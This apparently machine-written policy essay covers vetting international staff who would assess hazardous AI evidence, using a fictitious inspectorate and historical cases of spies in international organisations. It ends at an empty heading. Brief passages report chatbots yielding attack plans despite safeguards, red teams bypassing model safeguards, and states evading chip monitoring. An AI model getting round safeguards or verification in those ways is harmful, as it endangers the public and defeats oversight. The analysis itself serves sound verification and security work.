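# Security vetting of international staff who assess hazardous AI evidence

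## Why assessing AI evidence across borders raises a vetting problem

Security vetting means checking people who handle protected information, before they get access and while they have it. Governments routinely vet their own officials, soldiers and contractors, but international organisations find this much harder. It would be harder still for an organisation that had to judge whether an AI system is dangerous, because the evidence would often belong to one state and concern the conduct of another.

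Suppose two rival states, A and B, have agreed with others that nobody may run an AI system able to break into and disable a national power grid without human help. A's government announces that a company in B has built such a system, and B's government denies it. A has working attack programs that the model wrote and reports from an informant inside the company. A also wants someone to test the model itself, whose weights are stored on a server in B. The weights are the learned numbers that define the model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run it.

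All of this is hazardous AI evidence, which is material relevant to what an AI system can do that would cause harm if disclosed. Different people would be harmed in each case. The reports could lead B's police to the informant. Anyone who obtained the attack programs, in any country, could use them. The weights are worth a fortune to the company, and anyone who stole a copy would gain the capability that the agreement forbids. So A cannot simply publish its proof, nor B its defence. If an international body is to reach a finding, meaning a formal conclusion on whether the model crossed the threshold, a few people, called assessors, must read the material on everyone else's behalf.

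A's officials are unsuitable assessors because they are the accusers, and B would have to open its most valuable files to its main competitor. B's officials are also unsuitable, since they would be judging their own side and would have access to the informant's reports. Each government would be suspicious of assessors from the other country even if nobody had done anything wrong, because it knows what the other government can ask of its citizens. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens to assist the state's intelligence work, and Americans who hold security clearances must report many of their foreign contacts to the government.

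Relations between the two leading AI powers suggest how such a request would be received. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to take the output of American models, a practice known as distillation. The agencies added that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. China called the charge groundless. A Chinese assessor who spent a month collecting an American model's answers would look to those agencies like someone with official permission to do what they had accused the firms of doing covertly.

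Computers might be able to examine some of the evidence so that staff don't have to see it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that lets two parties run code they have both reviewed on inputs they keep secret from each other. B would supply the weights, the international body would supply the test, and each would learn only the result. But the Board doubts that the secrecy would hold against every state-level attacker. Experts' estimates for building special hardware to verify claims about AI range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. The Board considers such hardware attractive where the parties struggle to find an auditor they all trust, as they do here. Even if the hardware worked perfectly, people would still have to read the informant's reports and decide whether to believe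 them.

### What a clearance is, and why it stops at the border

A security clearance is a government's formal decision that a person may see information up to a stated level of secrecy, such as Secret or Top Secret. It is based on a background investigation, in which officials check police, court, tax and credit records and, for the higher levels, interview the applicant and people who know them well. Officials want to learn whether the applicant has told the truth, has debts or secrets that somebody could exploit, and has close ties to foreigners. Each state has a national security authority (unrelated to the US National Security Agency), which grants clearances and vouches for them to other states and organisations. Vetting is a wider term that covers both the investigation and the checks that continue after the clearance is granted.

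Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared person sees only what their current duties require. An assessor whose job is to test B's model is not entitled to the informant's name, however high the assessor's clearance.

Clearances are national because states control nearly everything needed to grant and enforce them. Country B will not open its police and intelligence files to a foreign investigator, if only because the files would show whom it suspects and how it came to suspect them. States also control who may investigate on their territory. An investigator from country A who asked people in B about a scientist's debts and love affairs would risk arrest as a spy. States enforce clearances through criminal law, but an international organisation has no police or prisons. It can dismiss an assessor who betrays it and then ask a government to prosecute, but that government may be the one that gained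 from the betrayal.

Better access to records would not remove a more basic obstacle, which is that a clearance certifies loyalty to the state that grants it. The first three of the thirteen guidelines that the United States adopted in 2017 for deciding clearances cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference. A rival state would want to keep an American who satisfies all three away from the files. Allies can tolerate this, and NATO's members accept one another's clearances, but rivals have no reason to do so.

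Some of the evidence an international assessor would need is already behind such national barriers. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of how the two governments handle advanced AI, notes that the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested models from the American company Anthropic since April 2024. They test, in a Top Secret setting, whether the models might help spread nuclear and radiological weapons. An executive order of June 2026 goes further by making the benchmark itself secret for deciding which models have advanced cyber capabilities, since publishing it could reveal what the government knows about attack and defence. An assessor without an American clearance could not learn what the benchmark is or whether a model had met it.

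People can be excluded because of their nationality even where nothing is secret. Asia Society also describes an order under US export rules to bar "foreign nationals" from using Anthropic's Fable 5, a commercial product, for fear that foreign adversaries would bypass its safeguards.

### Three different failures

People who call for "proper vetting" of assessors may have any of three dangers in mind. The first is espionage for a state, where an assessor secretly passes B's weights to A, or the informant's reports to B. The second is unauthorised disclosure to the public, where an assessor gives the evidence to a newspaper or posts it online. The third is a slanted finding, where an assessor shades a judgement to suit a government, which can happen without anyone leaking a document.

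Espionage, leaks and slanted findings do different kinds of damage. Espionage may go unnoticed for years. A leak of attack programs is obvious within hours, but nobody can retrieve them. A slanted finding could lead twenty governments to punish an innocent state or leave a dangerous model running.

The three also do not go together in one kind of person. An official on secondment, for example, works for the international body while her own government still employs her. She has handled secrets for twenty years without losing a page, and is about as unlikely as anyone to disclose them. But her next promotion depends on her ministry, and when a test result is ambiguous she reads it as the ministry would like, perhaps without noticing, so her findings are unsafe. A university researcher at the same body owes nothing to any government and would follow the evidence wherever it led. He also believes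 that people have a right to know about machines that could hurt them, and he might well tell a journalist if the body withheld an alarming result. A background investigation that looked mainly for debts, dishonesty and foreign contacts could pass them both.

The hardest assessor to vet is a placed agent, who works for an intelligence service from the start. A placed agent has good reason to be discreet and fair, because a good reputation brings access to the next case. Years of spotless conduct would therefore be fairly weak evidence against espionage, though they would be reasonable evidence against carelessness or bias.

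National vetting is designed to prevent spying and leaking. It is much less useful against bias towards an official's own government, since governments do not usually consider that a defect. For an international body, this bias may be the most common of the three problems, and attempts to reduce it could make another worse. For example, recruiting independent-minded academics instead of experienced officials would probably lead to fairer findings but more leaks.

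Disputes over an assessor's sympathies arise even within one government. In April 2026 the White House forced out the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main office for testing advanced models, four days into the job. Asia Society attributes this to his earlier work for Anthropic, which was then at odds with parts of the administration. If an American can lose such a post over a former employer, a foreign assessor is unlikely to have an easier time.

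### Where the diplomacy stands

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but that channel ended with the change of US administration. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to try again, and the plan became more specific at their Washington summit that September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, summarised the White House's terms. The two governments would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, with the next meeting by November, and would have a channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that both governments issued statements to this effect. It was unclear then which incidents would call for a message. Little had changed by mid-November, when EconoTimes'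 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had made public who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

An incident channel avoids most of the vetting problem. Each government decides what to report about its own country's models and picks its own people to answer the phone, so nobody has to read the other side's secrets. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides can set up such a mechanism without establishing strategic trust first, so long as they admit to shared vulnerabilities. Even this modest arrangement can fail. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not get through to their Chinese counterparts.

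It is unclear what the November round produced, or whether it took place as a separate meeting. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that talks in Shenzhen would cover the sharing of testing methods and a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, published a preview of the talks, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which listed first the question of what counts as a "major risk" and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. The two governments have not yet settled these definitions, so assessors cannot decide whether a model meets them.

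The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was firmer on one point, saying in an interview covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Five days after the summit, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the AI dialogue should take up next, still listed the dialogue's next session for November. By early December no news report of a separate session had come to light, though officials may have met without announcing it. The presidents are due to meet next in mid-December,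 at the G20 summit in Miami.

No international body yet has the power to make the kind of finding A wants. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but its forty members summarise existing research and do not carry out inspections. The European Commission comes closer, because EU law lets it evaluate general-purpose models on the European market and appoint independent experts to help. However, it regulates companies in one market and does not judge between rival powers.

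National evaluators also have limited authority. In the United States, CAISI has the testing skill, but it tests by voluntary agreement and cannot block a release. Asia Society finds no clearly empowered evaluator of advanced models in China. There is also little support in Washington for a stronger global arrangement. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump spoke against global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

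### An invented body with 60 assessors

Researchers have proposed several kinds of AI inspectorate, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has sent inspectors into nuclear plants for decades, but there is no working AI inspectorate whose staffing anyone could study. The example here is therefore fictitious, including its members and numbers. States A and B founded the inspectorate with twenty other states, and it employs 60 assessors. When a member lodges a complaint, the inspectorate has 30 days to report whether the model in question crossed the agreed threshold.

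The figures were chosen to make the choices hard. Sixty posts shared equally among 22 members would give each fewer than three, and many of the smaller members would struggle to find even two people able to test an advanced model. A and B have plenty of such people, but each objects to the other's. In the power-grid case, B is the inspected state, meaning that the assessors examine its projects. But B may bring the next complaint, so neither A nor B can demand rules that it would refuse to follow itself.

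Sixty is also a large number of people to judge correctly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each vetted assessor has a 1 in 100 chance of ever passing evidence to a government or the press, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of the 60 does so is then 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 per cent. A single assessor with access to the model weights is enough to leak them, but a lone assessor can slant a finding only by persuading colleagues or drafting the text.

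A background investigation for a high-level clearance commonly takes months. If the body started vetting only when A's complaint arrived, it would probably miss the deadline. It has to choose and vet its assessors beforehand, without knowing which state they will inspect or whose secrets they will read.

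## How international staff have spied or been used by states

International organisations have employed spies before, and anyone designing an AI inspectorate would want to know how those spies got in. Courts have tested very little of the record. Much of the rest comes from defectors, governments accusing their rivals, or people who spoke to journalists anonymously. Even a conviction may not establish that someone was a spy, for example if he was jailed for using a false passport.

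### Soviet officials at the United Nations

The largest known case is the Soviet Union's use of the UN Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff. Its members swear not to seek or accept instructions from any government. In 1984 the UN and its agencies employed almost 800 Soviet citizens, 69 of them at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985). American intelligence agencies wrote the report for the committee during the Cold War, so it is a detailed accusation by a government.

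In their account, Soviet ministries nominated candidates for UN jobs, and citizens did not apply themselves. The KGB (the main Soviet intelligence and security service) investigated the candidates' backgrounds, and the Communist Party's Central Committee approved them. If a candidate was an intelligence officer, the KGB invented the career history on the application form, so the UN was in effect relying on checks by the service that was placing the agents. The KGB also controlled the UN's own information office in Moscow, which handled the paperwork.

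Once in post, Soviet UN staff took orders from the Soviet mission, their country's diplomatic delegation to the UN. The mission graded their work and took their entire UN salary, then paid them what a Soviet diplomat of the same rank earned, plus 10 per cent. The United States estimated that about a quarter were intelligence officers. All the others had to help the KGB when it asked. An economist with real qualifications and no intelligence training could have passed an honest background check, but he would still have had to show the mission whatever he was working on.

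UN posts were useful to spies even though few of the UN's own papers were worth stealing. One Scandinavian ambassador told Newell, who wrote about the subject for the Boston Globe in February 1985, that it was hard to see the value of such secrets. UN employees could travel around the United States when Soviet diplomats could not, and their UN identification did not show their nationality. They could also influence conference papers while they were being drafted. At the IAEA they had legitimate access to Western equipment, software and databases.

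The KGB was also keen to get into the personnel and legal offices, whose files showed which employees had money troubles, bad marriages or grievances. From 1978 to 1983, the head of UN personnel in Geneva was a Soviet official whom the press had already linked to the KGB. An AI inspectorate that vetted its own assessors would hold 60 such files, probably more detailed, and would have to guard them about as carefully as the evidence.

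Arkady Shevchenko was a UN under secretary general and the most senior Soviet citizen in the organisation from 1973 until April 1978, when he defected to the United States. The New York Times' *Spying at the U.N* (1985) quotes his memoir as saying that every Soviet national who took the UN oath had to commit perjury. The Cipher Brief, an American security news site, reports in a piece about a British file declassified in 2021 that he also said half the Soviet staff in New York and Geneva were intelligence officers or had intelligence tasks. US intelligence officials gave Newell a figure of one third for the KGB alone. These estimates count different things, so they may conflict less than they appear to. Although Shevchenko, as a defector, had reasons to tell his hosts what they wanted to hear, he was well placed to know.

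He was also a spy. The Cipher Brief says the CIA recruited him before he defected and persuaded him to stay at the UN as its agent. One of the UN's most senior officials was therefore secretly working for the United States while the Soviets believed he was working for them. Nominations for his post went to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, so his government had probably vetted him as thoroughly as it could.

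A court tested one part of the story. In May 1978, a month after Shevchenko defected, the FBI arrested two Secretariat employees, Valdik Enger and Rudolf Chernyayev, in New Jersey. They thought they had recruited a source in the US Navy, but he was working for the FBI, which caught them collecting film he had left for them. An Associated Press report from the time, *F.B.I. charges two Russian diplomats in 'classic spy case'*, describes Chernyayev as a UN personnel officer and the secrets as data on anti-submarine warfare. According to the FBI's *A Byte Out of History*, they were the first Soviet officials to stand trial for espionage in the United States. The court convicted both, and the US government later exchanged them for five Soviet dissidents. A third man had diplomatic immunity and only had to leave the country.

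The trial proved that two UN employees had spied on the UN's host country, but it did not establish how many of their colleagues were doing the same. The secrets involved belonged to the US Navy. A similar case in 1986 ended without a trial when Gennady Zakharov, a Soviet physicist at the Secretariat, pleaded no contest and went home. *The Impasse Ends*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that he repeatedly denied being a spy.

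The UN did little in response. The Secretary-General blocked some Soviet appointments, but he needed Moscow's support for his diplomacy. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence complained that nobody had made a comprehensive effort to enforce the oath. The United States used its powers as host country instead. Congress extended its travel restrictions on Soviet-bloc diplomats to Secretariat staff from the same countries, and the State Department ordered the Soviet mission to shrink from 275 people to 170, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Espionage at the United Nations*, which argued for stronger measures.

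Senior UN officials told Newell that they would routinely "freeze out" Soviet staff when discussing anything important. That may be tolerable in a large bureaucracy, but if the AI inspectorate's assessors did it to colleagues from state B, they would lose the help of people who knew B's industry, and B would have a good reason to reject the finding.

### American intelligence and the inspectors in Iraq

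The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) is a closer precedent for an AI inspectorate, since its staff went into a hostile state's secret facilities. The Security Council set it up after the 1991 Gulf War to eliminate Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq had long called UNSCOM a den of American and British spies. In January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Iraq's security services, allegedly to help undermine Saddam Hussein's government. The New York Times then quoted US officials as saying that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. Richard Butler, the Australian who led UNSCOM, replied that it had "never conducted spying for anyone", according to the news agency IPS (2023).

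The press reports contained two separate allegations. The first was that intelligence officers served undercover as inspectors. They would have been placed agents, and the government that supplied them would have vouched for them. The second was that the inspectorate's access or equipment was used for eavesdropping. This need not have involved a disloyal employee, Butler could have denied it in good faith, and vetting would not have stopped it. The claim about undercover inspectors is more credible than Iraq's accusations were, because it came from American officials and embarrassed their own government. But the officials were anonymous, and no court has tested what they said.

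It is hard to say how much the affair harmed UNSCOM. The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, so the newspaper reports did not drive them out. But the reports supported Iraq's main complaint while the Security Council was deciding whether to send inspectors back. A year later the Council replaced UNSCOM, most of whose staff had been lent by governments, with a new commission whose inspectors had UN contracts. Inspections did not resume until November 2002, though Iraq's obstruction and disagreements within the Council would have caused much of this delay anyway. Iran has since made similar accusations against the IAEA.

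States have spied on the UN without help from its staff. IPS cites a Der Spiegel report, based on documents from the whistleblower Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency broke the encryption on the UN's internal video calls. The number of calls it decrypted rose from 12 to 458 in under three weeks. Clare Short, a former British minister, said British agents had bugged Secretary-General Kofi Annan's office before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

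An AI inspectorate would be exposed in the same way. It would probably have to buy chips and testing software from companies in A or B. A would also learn a good deal about B's technology from a record of how B's model behaved under test, whatever the inspectorate found.

### The intern with a Brazilian passport

In April 2022 the Dutch authorities refused entry to a man who was about to start an internship at the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. His passport was in the name of Viktor Muller Ferreira, a Brazilian. Two months later the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD (2022), announced that he was really Sergey Cherkasov, an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The ICC was investigating possible Russian war crimes in Ukraine and in the 2008 war in Georgia. As an intern he would have had access to the court's building and computer systems, could have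 recruited sources there, and might have been able to influence cases.

Several institutions had accepted Cherkasov's false identity before the ICC did, and each acceptance made his next application look more ordinary. An FBI agent's sworn statement of March 2023, in the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Sergey Vladimirovich Cherkasov*, describes how he built the identity. He started with a Brazilian birth certificate, issued in 2009, that named a real Brazilian woman as his mother. He used the false identity to get official papers and then a passport. The United States gave him two visas, and a university in Washington admitted him to a master's degree. An American bank opened accounts for him, and he made about 117 cash deposits totalling more than $89,000.

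A background investigation of the kind used for high-level clearances would have had a good chance of exposing Ferreira's false identity. A close relative of his supposed mother did not know of her having a child. The photograph on his Brazilian driving licence showed someone else. His university application said that his parents had died when he was a young child. However, the woman on the birth certificate had died when Ferreira would have been an adult, and the man he named as his father died in 2019.

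However, somebody had to interview people in Brazil and compare Brazilian records to discover this, and an organisation hiring an intern would rarely do that. If it had telephoned his referees, it might only have reached people who sincerely believed he was Ferreira. He had a five-page life story, apparently for memorising, that explained why he looked German and hated fish.

In July 2022 a Brazilian court convicted Cherkasov of fraud and sentenced him to 15 years in prison. A federal court later reduced the sentence (The Brazilian Report, 2023). The conviction established that he had used a false identity. The Dutch, American and Brazilian authorities all say that he worked for Russian intelligence, but no trial has tested that claim. Russia confirmed that he was its citizen and requested his extradition on drug trafficking charges.

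Brazil authorised his expulsion in July 2026 without naming a destination, according to Justice Info's *Brazil authorizes expulsion of Russian accused of espionage*. The US government was unhappy because the order clears his way back to Moscow, Petrov (2026) reports in *Brazil Clears an Alleged Russian Spy's Path Home. The US Objects*. It is unclear whether he has left.

The AIVD points out that officers like Cherkasov can get information that would be closed to a Russian, because they pose as foreigners. If the AI inspectorate barred nationals of A and B from cases between the two, it would keep out many people with divided loyalties, but it would also make a false identity from one of the other twenty member states more valuable.

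### Hungary and the European Commission

A state can also spy on an organisation it belongs to. Panyi (2025), in *Inside the Fall of Viktor Orbán's Secret Brussels Spy Network*, reported that Hungary had spied on the European Union between 2012 and 2018. He worked with Belgian and German journalists and spoke to more than a dozen insiders, most of them unnamed. They told him that Hungary's foreign intelligence service had profiled every Hungarian at the European Commission who might be useful, and that officers posing as diplomats had then befriended the promising ones.

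The head of the network, whom Panyi calls V., met one Commission official two to four times a year, usually in parks. Eventually V. asked the official to sign a paper agreeing to become a secret collaborator, and offered to find money for an organisation that the official cared about. The official refused. Another officer asked a second official for internal documents, saying "we're both Hungarians, working for the same goal", but also failed.

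Some of the pressure was to change Commission reports rather than to supply information. Officials who worked on economic and financial matters said that intelligence officers had told them what to rewrite and what to take out. A government could try to slant an AI inspectorate's finding in the same way.

The EU's own security procedures helped the Hungarians. EU staff who need to see classified documents must first pass a security screening, and the EU sends their papers to their home country's intelligence service to carry it out. One Commission source complained that this showed Budapest exactly which Hungarians handled the most sensitive files. Another Hungarian officer, known as E., was later seconded to an EU counterintelligence unit. Two Commission officials who recognised the name wrote to the security department, which replied that the matter was not serious and that the secondment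 would end in a few days.

V.'s haste exposed the network. Officials in Budapest wanted answers within a day, so officers sometimes sent contacts ordinary text messages, and V. approached people so openly that some of them reported him. By 2017 his cover was blown.

The Commission opened an inquiry after the story broke and closed it in May 2026. It found no evidence that Hungary had successfully recruited any Commission staff, according to *EU clears Hungary's Várhelyi in Brussels spying probe* (Zsiros, 2026). It also cleared Olivér Várhelyi, now a European commissioner, who ran Hungary's mission in Brussels from 2015 to 2019 and says he knew nothing of the spying. But the inquiry did confirm that Hungarian intelligence officers at the mission had approached Commission officials, according to *Hungarian spy ring targeted EU officials, Commission probe concludes* (Telex, 2026), which drew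 on a document Politico had seen.

The Commission now accepts that the network existed, but it has not been proven that anyone was recruited. One of Panyi's sources spoke of secret collaborators who were exposed along with V., but Panyi could not find out how many EU officials, if any, had agreed to help. The Commission admitted that it had limited means of finding out. It believes the activity stopped in 2016, but Panyi reports that V. was meeting an official until 2017.

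### What a background check could have caught

These cases involve five types of compromise, and a check before hiring would have been of very uneven use against them.

| Type | Example | Could a background check have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Placed agent | Soviet intelligence officers with invented careers | Possibly, if somebody other than the home state had done it |
| Official under home-state pressure | Soviet specialists who had to report to their mission | No, since their past could be entirely genuine |
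| Recruit made in service | Shevchenko, recruited by the CIA | Unlikely, though it might have shown debts or grievances that a recruiter could use |
| False identity | Cherkasov | Yes, with interviews and records from Brazil |
| Exploited organisation | The UN's video calls | No, since no employee was involved |

A thorough background investigation would work best against false identities. These are probably the rarest of the five, because an intelligence service needs years to build one.

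Pressure from a home state may be the easiest kind of influence to see, though a background investigation would miss it. Newell reported that Soviet UN staff lived together in a Russian compound and travelled to work in chartered buses. Anyone could have asked who paid an official, who decided the official's next job, and whether the official's family was still at home. The UN knew most of the answers but was reluctant to act on them. An AI inspectorate that needed B's permission to enter its data centres might be just as reluctant.

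Recruitment of serving staff is harder to prevent, because a recruiter may approach them years after they were vetted. The Hungarian case suggests that colleagues are then the best source of warning, as long as someone takes their reports of an approach seriously.

### The cases that never became public

Nearly everyone described here is known because something went wrong for the spy or the spy's employer. The FBI caught Enger and Chernyayev in a trap, and V. was careless. Shevchenko's work for the CIA became public only after he defected. The AIVD says that officers living under false identities often remain undetected. Five known spies would imply about 25 in total if one in five is ever exposed, or about 100 if one in twenty is. There is no public evidence to show which rate is closer to the truth.

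The record also disproportionately involves countries that Western intelligence services watch. A Cipher Brief article says that Western governments surely used the UN as cover too, but that documentary evidence is hard to find. The cases above do not include disclosures to the public, such as the leak of internal documents from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

These cases also leave out vetting's successes. An organisation that rejected a placed agent would seldom announce it, and might never learn that the applicant was an agent. The people in these cases passed their checks, but that is partly because those who failed never became cases, so the cases don't show that checks are useless. They also can't be used to test the 1 in 100 chance of betrayal assumed earlier for each of the 60 assessors, because they include only the international officials who were found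 out, not all those who betrayed their employers.

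## Sorting the evidence and the posts that need access

Background checks would probably have missed several of the people described above. An inspectorate can limit the damage from the next such person by first deciding what its assessors need to read, and then whom to trust with it. For example, an assessor who never sees an informant's reports can't use them to expose the informant.

The inspectorate should sort evidence by the harm a leak would do. National labels such as Secret are based on harm to the state that owns the information, but a leak of hazardous AI evidence may hurt people in any country. The inspectorate would therefore need its own grades, just as the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, has its own.

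### Four classes of evidence

Intelligence that reveals a source can get the source killed. If B's police identify A's informant, A cannot undo what they do to him, although with a few hours' warning it might get him out of the country. His identity needs to stay secret for as long as he or his family live within B's reach, which could be fifty years. Removing his name may not protect him, because B can work out from an account of a five-person meeting that one of the five is talking to A.

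Company secrets include weights and training methods, which need different handling. Weights are billions of numbers, and nobody learns much by reading them. Assessors only have to run tests on the model, so nobody should have access to read the weights, and no one person should be able to unlock them. A training method may fit on two pages, and an engineer who has read it cannot forget it. If it leaks, the company bears most of the loss, which money can partly make up for, and the method may lose its value within a year or two as competitors find something better. Leaked weights are worse because nobody can recall the copies. If the model really can disable power grids, everyone with an electricity supply is at risk until grid operators fix the weaknesses it exploits.

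AI outputs that explain how to carry out an attack endanger the public. Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, reported that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office had obtained detailed attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite the companies' safeguards. The public could be told about that finding, but anyone who obtained the plans themselves could try to carry them out. Code that exploits a software flaw stays dangerous until the software's owners fix the flaw, which may take days for a web browser and years for the equipment in an electricity substation. A recipe for a poison may stay dangerous indefinitely.

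Ordinary records, such as logs of computing use and electricity bills, are usually the least harmful. A leak might help a competitor for some months. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns, however, that even basic facts such as a data centre's location or capacity could reveal other strategic information. The inspectorate should grade the whole collection as well as each page, because a year of logs might let A estimate the size of B's next model, even if a single day's log reveals little.

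Some items belong to more than one class. A's attack programs would show a reader how to carry out an attack, and they could also expose the informant if only three people at the company had access to them. The safest rule is to give a document the grade of its most dangerous part until somebody has separated the parts.

A knows best what would expose its informant, but it also has a motive to exaggerate the risk. If A could mark every document as source-revealing, B could challenge very little of the case against it. A should therefore propose the grade, and the inspectorate should be free to dispute it. A could still withhold the document, but the inspectorate should then give it no weight.

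### Who needs a clearance at the national institutes

National bodies that test AI models already set different vetting requirements for different posts. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, recently advertised two jobs with very different conditions. One, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, with a deadline of 6 September 2026, was for someone to study what specialised biological models could enable. The successful applicant had to pass the Security Check before appointment and also undergo Developed Vetting, a more searching investigation. The institute would sponsor people who had no clearance, but it normally expected five years' residence in the UK for the Security Check and around ten for Developed Vetting, presumably so that investigators could check an applicant's past.

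The other job, on the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, involved finding ways around the safeguards on advanced models. The institute required only a criminal record check and the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, the government's basic pre-employment check. It strongly preferred people eligible for a counter-terrorist check, and said it might be able to hire applicants of any nationality.

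The American centre, CAISI, has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). It employs only US citizens. Early in 2026, under its old name, it sought people to evaluate the hacking abilities of AI models. Applicants had to hold a current TS/SCI clearance, a Top Secret clearance with approval to see especially restricted intelligence. CAISI's May notice, *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations*, required the same clearance. Most university biologists don't have one, so they could not have applied. CAISI's notices for an evaluator of biological models and a general assessor of advanced AI did not list a clearance among the qualifications, though the jobs may still have needed one.

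In both of the stricter notices, CAISI's reason was that the duties required "immediate access to classified intelligence". National clearances seem to depend mainly on contact with state secrets, and much less on contact with dangerous AI outputs. A reliable way around a model's safeguards could do more damage than many classified documents, yet the British team that looks for such methods had the lighter checks. The institute may well restrict access in ways that a job advertisement would not mention. But an inspectorate that copied only the clearance rules would protect the attack programs rather poorly, even though it would protect A's intelligence well.

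American companies already let their government see very sensitive material. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified environments. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and evaluators from across the government could take part. The US government already regulates these companies and buys from them. They would probably be far more reluctant to give the same models to an inspectorate with staff from 22 states.

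Nuclear risk raises a further difficulty because the correct answers are secret. A reader can't judge whether a chatbot has given working instructions for a nuclear weapon without knowing what working instructions look like. American law classifies nuclear weapon design information separately, as Restricted Data, and the Department of Energy grants separate clearances for it, called Q and L. The National Nuclear Security Administration, whose Top Secret tests of Anthropic's models were described earlier, is part of that department.

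An assessor from a state without nuclear weapons could not mark the chatbot's answers, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its nuclear-armed members from helping such states build these weapons. So the inspectorate might have to accept a bare verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous" from cleared experts in nuclear-armed states. It could at least ask experts from two rival states to mark the same answers separately.

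### Grading the posts

The inspectorate can grade its own posts in three steps. It lists the questions it must answer to reach a finding, chooses the least revealing evidence that would answer each one, and works out the fewest people needed to check that evidence properly. Each post then gets the grade of the most dangerous material its holder reads. The inspectorate can do all this before a complaint arrives, which matters when the deadline is 30 days.

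The questions will be similar from case to case. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the problem is the same whatever the rule. Inspectors have to identify which models, data and code somebody used so they can test them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) names three main difficulties in testing another country's model: making sure it is the right model, keeping both sides' secrets safe, and having a test that works. In the power-grid case, the list might look like this.

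| Question | Least revealing evidence | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the model that A complained about? | A digital fingerprint of the weights, checked against company records | 2 engineers |
| Can it disable a grid without human help? | Its score on a mock grid, with a record of the decisive steps | 4 attack specialists |
| Did A's attack programs come from it? | The programs, and what the model writes when it gets the same task | The same 4 specialists |
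| Is the company hiding another version? | Logs of chip use and electricity | 6 analysts |
| Is the informant telling the truth? | A's written answers to questions, then edited reports if necessary | 2 intelligence specialists, if the finding is still open |

A digital fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code changes, so the engineers can confirm that the company runs the same model that the inspectorate tested. They would do this on the company's server, without ever holding a copy of the weights.

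The analysts need the logs because the fingerprint would not show whether the company had a more dangerous model elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, a method in which a data centre records what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. Inspectors could check the record by repeating some of the work in a data centre that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order". The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests the parties could build and guard one jointly.

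The mock grid would not remove the need for readers either. A high score might mean only that the model had found a password the test's designers accidentally left accessible. Someone who understands attacks has to read the decisive steps to find out, and will then know how to carry them out.

The informant's reports come last and might stay closed. A used them to decide where to look, but if a test on B's server settles the question, the finding does not depend on them. They could become the main evidence if B refused the test. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, but that states could probably evade monitoring devices in or around chips until research advances much further. An inspectorate might therefore have to rely in its early years on the kind of evidence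 that puts individuals in most danger.

This plan uses 14 readers, of whom only six (the attack specialists and the intelligence specialists) see anything that could expose a source or show how to carry out an attack. The inspectorate would need more than six people with the strictest vetting, since some will be ill, busy with another case or nationals of a state in the dispute, and an expert on power grids cannot stand in for a biologist. Suppose 20 of the 60 posts get the strictest grade and the other 40 get lighter checks.

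### How the number of readers changes the risk

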